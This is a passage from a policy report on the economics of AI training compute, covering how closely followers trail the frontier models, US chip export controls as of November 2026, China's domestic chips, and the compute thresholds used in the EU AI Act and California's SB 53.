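- the purchase of the cluster. At the $35,000 per chip of Colossus, 2,048 chips would cost about $72 million.
- salaries, which made up 29% to 49% of development costs in the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined.

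Even $150 million would have been far less than OpenAI was spending. DeepSeek therefore showed that a company with a small cluster and a strong team could come close to the frontier of 2024, but not that a newcomer could do so for $5.6 million.

### Following is cheaper than leading

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about 4.2-fold each year, given yearly gains of 2.8-fold in compute efficiency and 1.49-fold in chip performance per dollar. At that rate, matching the result of a $490 million run would cost about $7 million three years later. If Magic's claimed 50-fold saving holds for general-purpose models, the cost would fall to that level sooner. Epoch AI found that running models also became cheaper, with the price per token at a given level of performance falling more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

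Developers with much less compute have in fact stayed close to the leaders:

| Comparison | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026, general capability | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind US ones since 2023, general capability | 7 months |

Epoch AI measured the four-month lag on its index of many benchmarks, and a later entry in its *Data Insights* gives the figure for cyber capability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found a similar cyber lag of four to seven months. Chinese models have lagged by four to fourteen months, and Epoch AI notes that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

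These lags are surprisingly short for the difference in compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a 2.5- to 5-fold difference in effective compute. But pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4, an older model.

Part of the explanation is probably that followers learn from leaders. A company that knows which methods work can skip many of the experiments that found them. It can also train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. They expected followers to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs, and MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.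 The index covers only released models, so followers may lag further behind the leaders' unreleased ones.

A cheaper method does not by itself help a follower catch up, because the leaders can use it too, on more chips. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, it will rise from $490 million to about $21 billion in the three years it takes for the cost of training a model as capable as Grok 4 to fall to $7 million. Leaders can also recover more of what they spend. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

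Only a few firms can therefore compete to be first. Five developers used more than a third of the world's AI compute in 2025, and all the models at the frontier came from companies with access to clusters worth billions of dollars. Other companies have come within a few months of the frontier with budgets in the tens or hundreds of millions. That lag matters a great deal to a company selling access to the best model, but much less to a government worried about a dangerous capability, which would have only those months to prepare before many others could obtain it.

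### Why a large cluster is easy to see and to restrict

Only around a dozen companies own data centres capable of training frontier models, according to Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate compute and are cited in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A gigawatt site draws as much power as a large city district. Its construction, cooling equipment and power lines are visible from the air, so Epoch AI can track such sites even when their owners say little about them. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large numbers of chips.

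The supply of chips is even more concentrated than their ownership. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from very few suppliers. A government that controls one of these steps can block sales of chips or equipment to another country. Software and research papers are much harder to restrict because they are so easy to copy.

Even so, governments know less than they could about the leading AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies now run most of them and publish little about them. They suggest requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the total size of their infrastructure.

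### US export controls in November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. It later made an exception for Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Nvidia sent the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop these sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia made this decision itself, without a new US ban, as the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) indicates.

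Until that month, a Chinese company could also rent American chips in a third country without importing any. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main changes:

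- Suppliers need a US licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States.

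Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that chips sent to those five countries were more likely than usual to end up elsewhere (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain licences.

"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million in one data centre or several linked ones, according to 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a Korean news report. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 it is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Frontier models are trained on far more chips, but at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, so a developer under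 the limit could still train a useful model.

The controls have probably limited the number of chips in Chinese hands. Epoch AI found that the Chinese share of the world's AI compute had fallen to 5%, and judged that smuggling could not close the gap. It cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024, when closing the gap would have taken millions. But the controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, since their models have remained about seven months behind it.

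Chips rented abroad may be one reason. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China, but it does not describe the evidence. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, the new rule could hurt Chinese developers more than the end of H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, which gives some idea of how much demand for Nvidia's chips depends on China.

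### China's own chips and Z.ai's gigawatt site

China was already refusing most H200 deliveries before Nvidia stopped selling the chip. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. That measure may overstate Huawei's computing power if its chips perform less well in practice.

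Z.ai, which develops the GLM models and is on a US trade blacklist, has the most ambitious project. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the company has finished building a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. Z.ai also runs several clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips.

At a gigawatt, the site would be close to Colossus 2 in power, but probably not in computing capacity, since Chinese chips generally do less computation per watt. It is also unclear how soon chips will fill it. A typical site of this size costs $38 billion, while Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025. Building in China may be cheaper, but Z.ai would still need a lot of outside money. If the company can train a leading model there, US controls on finished chips will have become much less effective, and controls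 on chipmaking equipment will matter more.

### Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Lawmakers also use compute to decide which models need special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

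At the speed and price used above, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and reaching 10^26 about $140 million. The thresholds separate recent models as follows:

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pretraining only | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | No |
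| Llama 3, largest version | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Critics object that better methods make any fixed compute threshold out of date. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.8-fold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^25 in a little over two years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far more capable than the largest Llama 3 model, but its pretraining compute is just under the European threshold, which the Llama model exceeds.

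Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter. It picks out the developers most likely to reach a new capability first, without burdening every small company and university, and regulators can then look more closely. The European Commission can also adjust its threshold and designate a model below it because of its abilities or number of users, and a California state agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year. These replies work well for the first model with a dangerous capability, but less well for the cheaper copies that follow, which may stay below the threshold and have openly available parameters.

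Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model for little extra compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, though more capable, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Both laws count compute spent after pretraining. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and the AI Act's explanatory text includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. This accounts for a very large reinforcement learning stage, such as Grok 4's, but not for a large gain in capability from a small amount of extra training.

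Safety standards based on pretraining loss, as Pachocki proposed, would reflect gains from better pretraining methods but miss nearly all gains from reinforcement learning. Capability tests would measure both, but developers can run them only once they have a model to test, whereas they can estimate training compute before training starts.

Dispersing a training run does not change how the law defines it, because the law counts FLOP wherever the chips are. But governments might no longer be able to detect a run that its developer failed to report. Volunteer training runs are not yet a concern, since Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the European compute threshold. Heim and Pilz argue that a frontier run across many small data centres would still need so many chips, and so much fibre between sites, that only a few large companies could attempt it. They also suggest that cloud companies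 should share information so that a customer could not hide a large run by dividing it among several of them.

Their argument is weaker for reinforcement learning. A developer could spread the machines that generate the model's attempts at tasks across rented data centres in several countries, leaving only a much smaller training cluster for a government to find.
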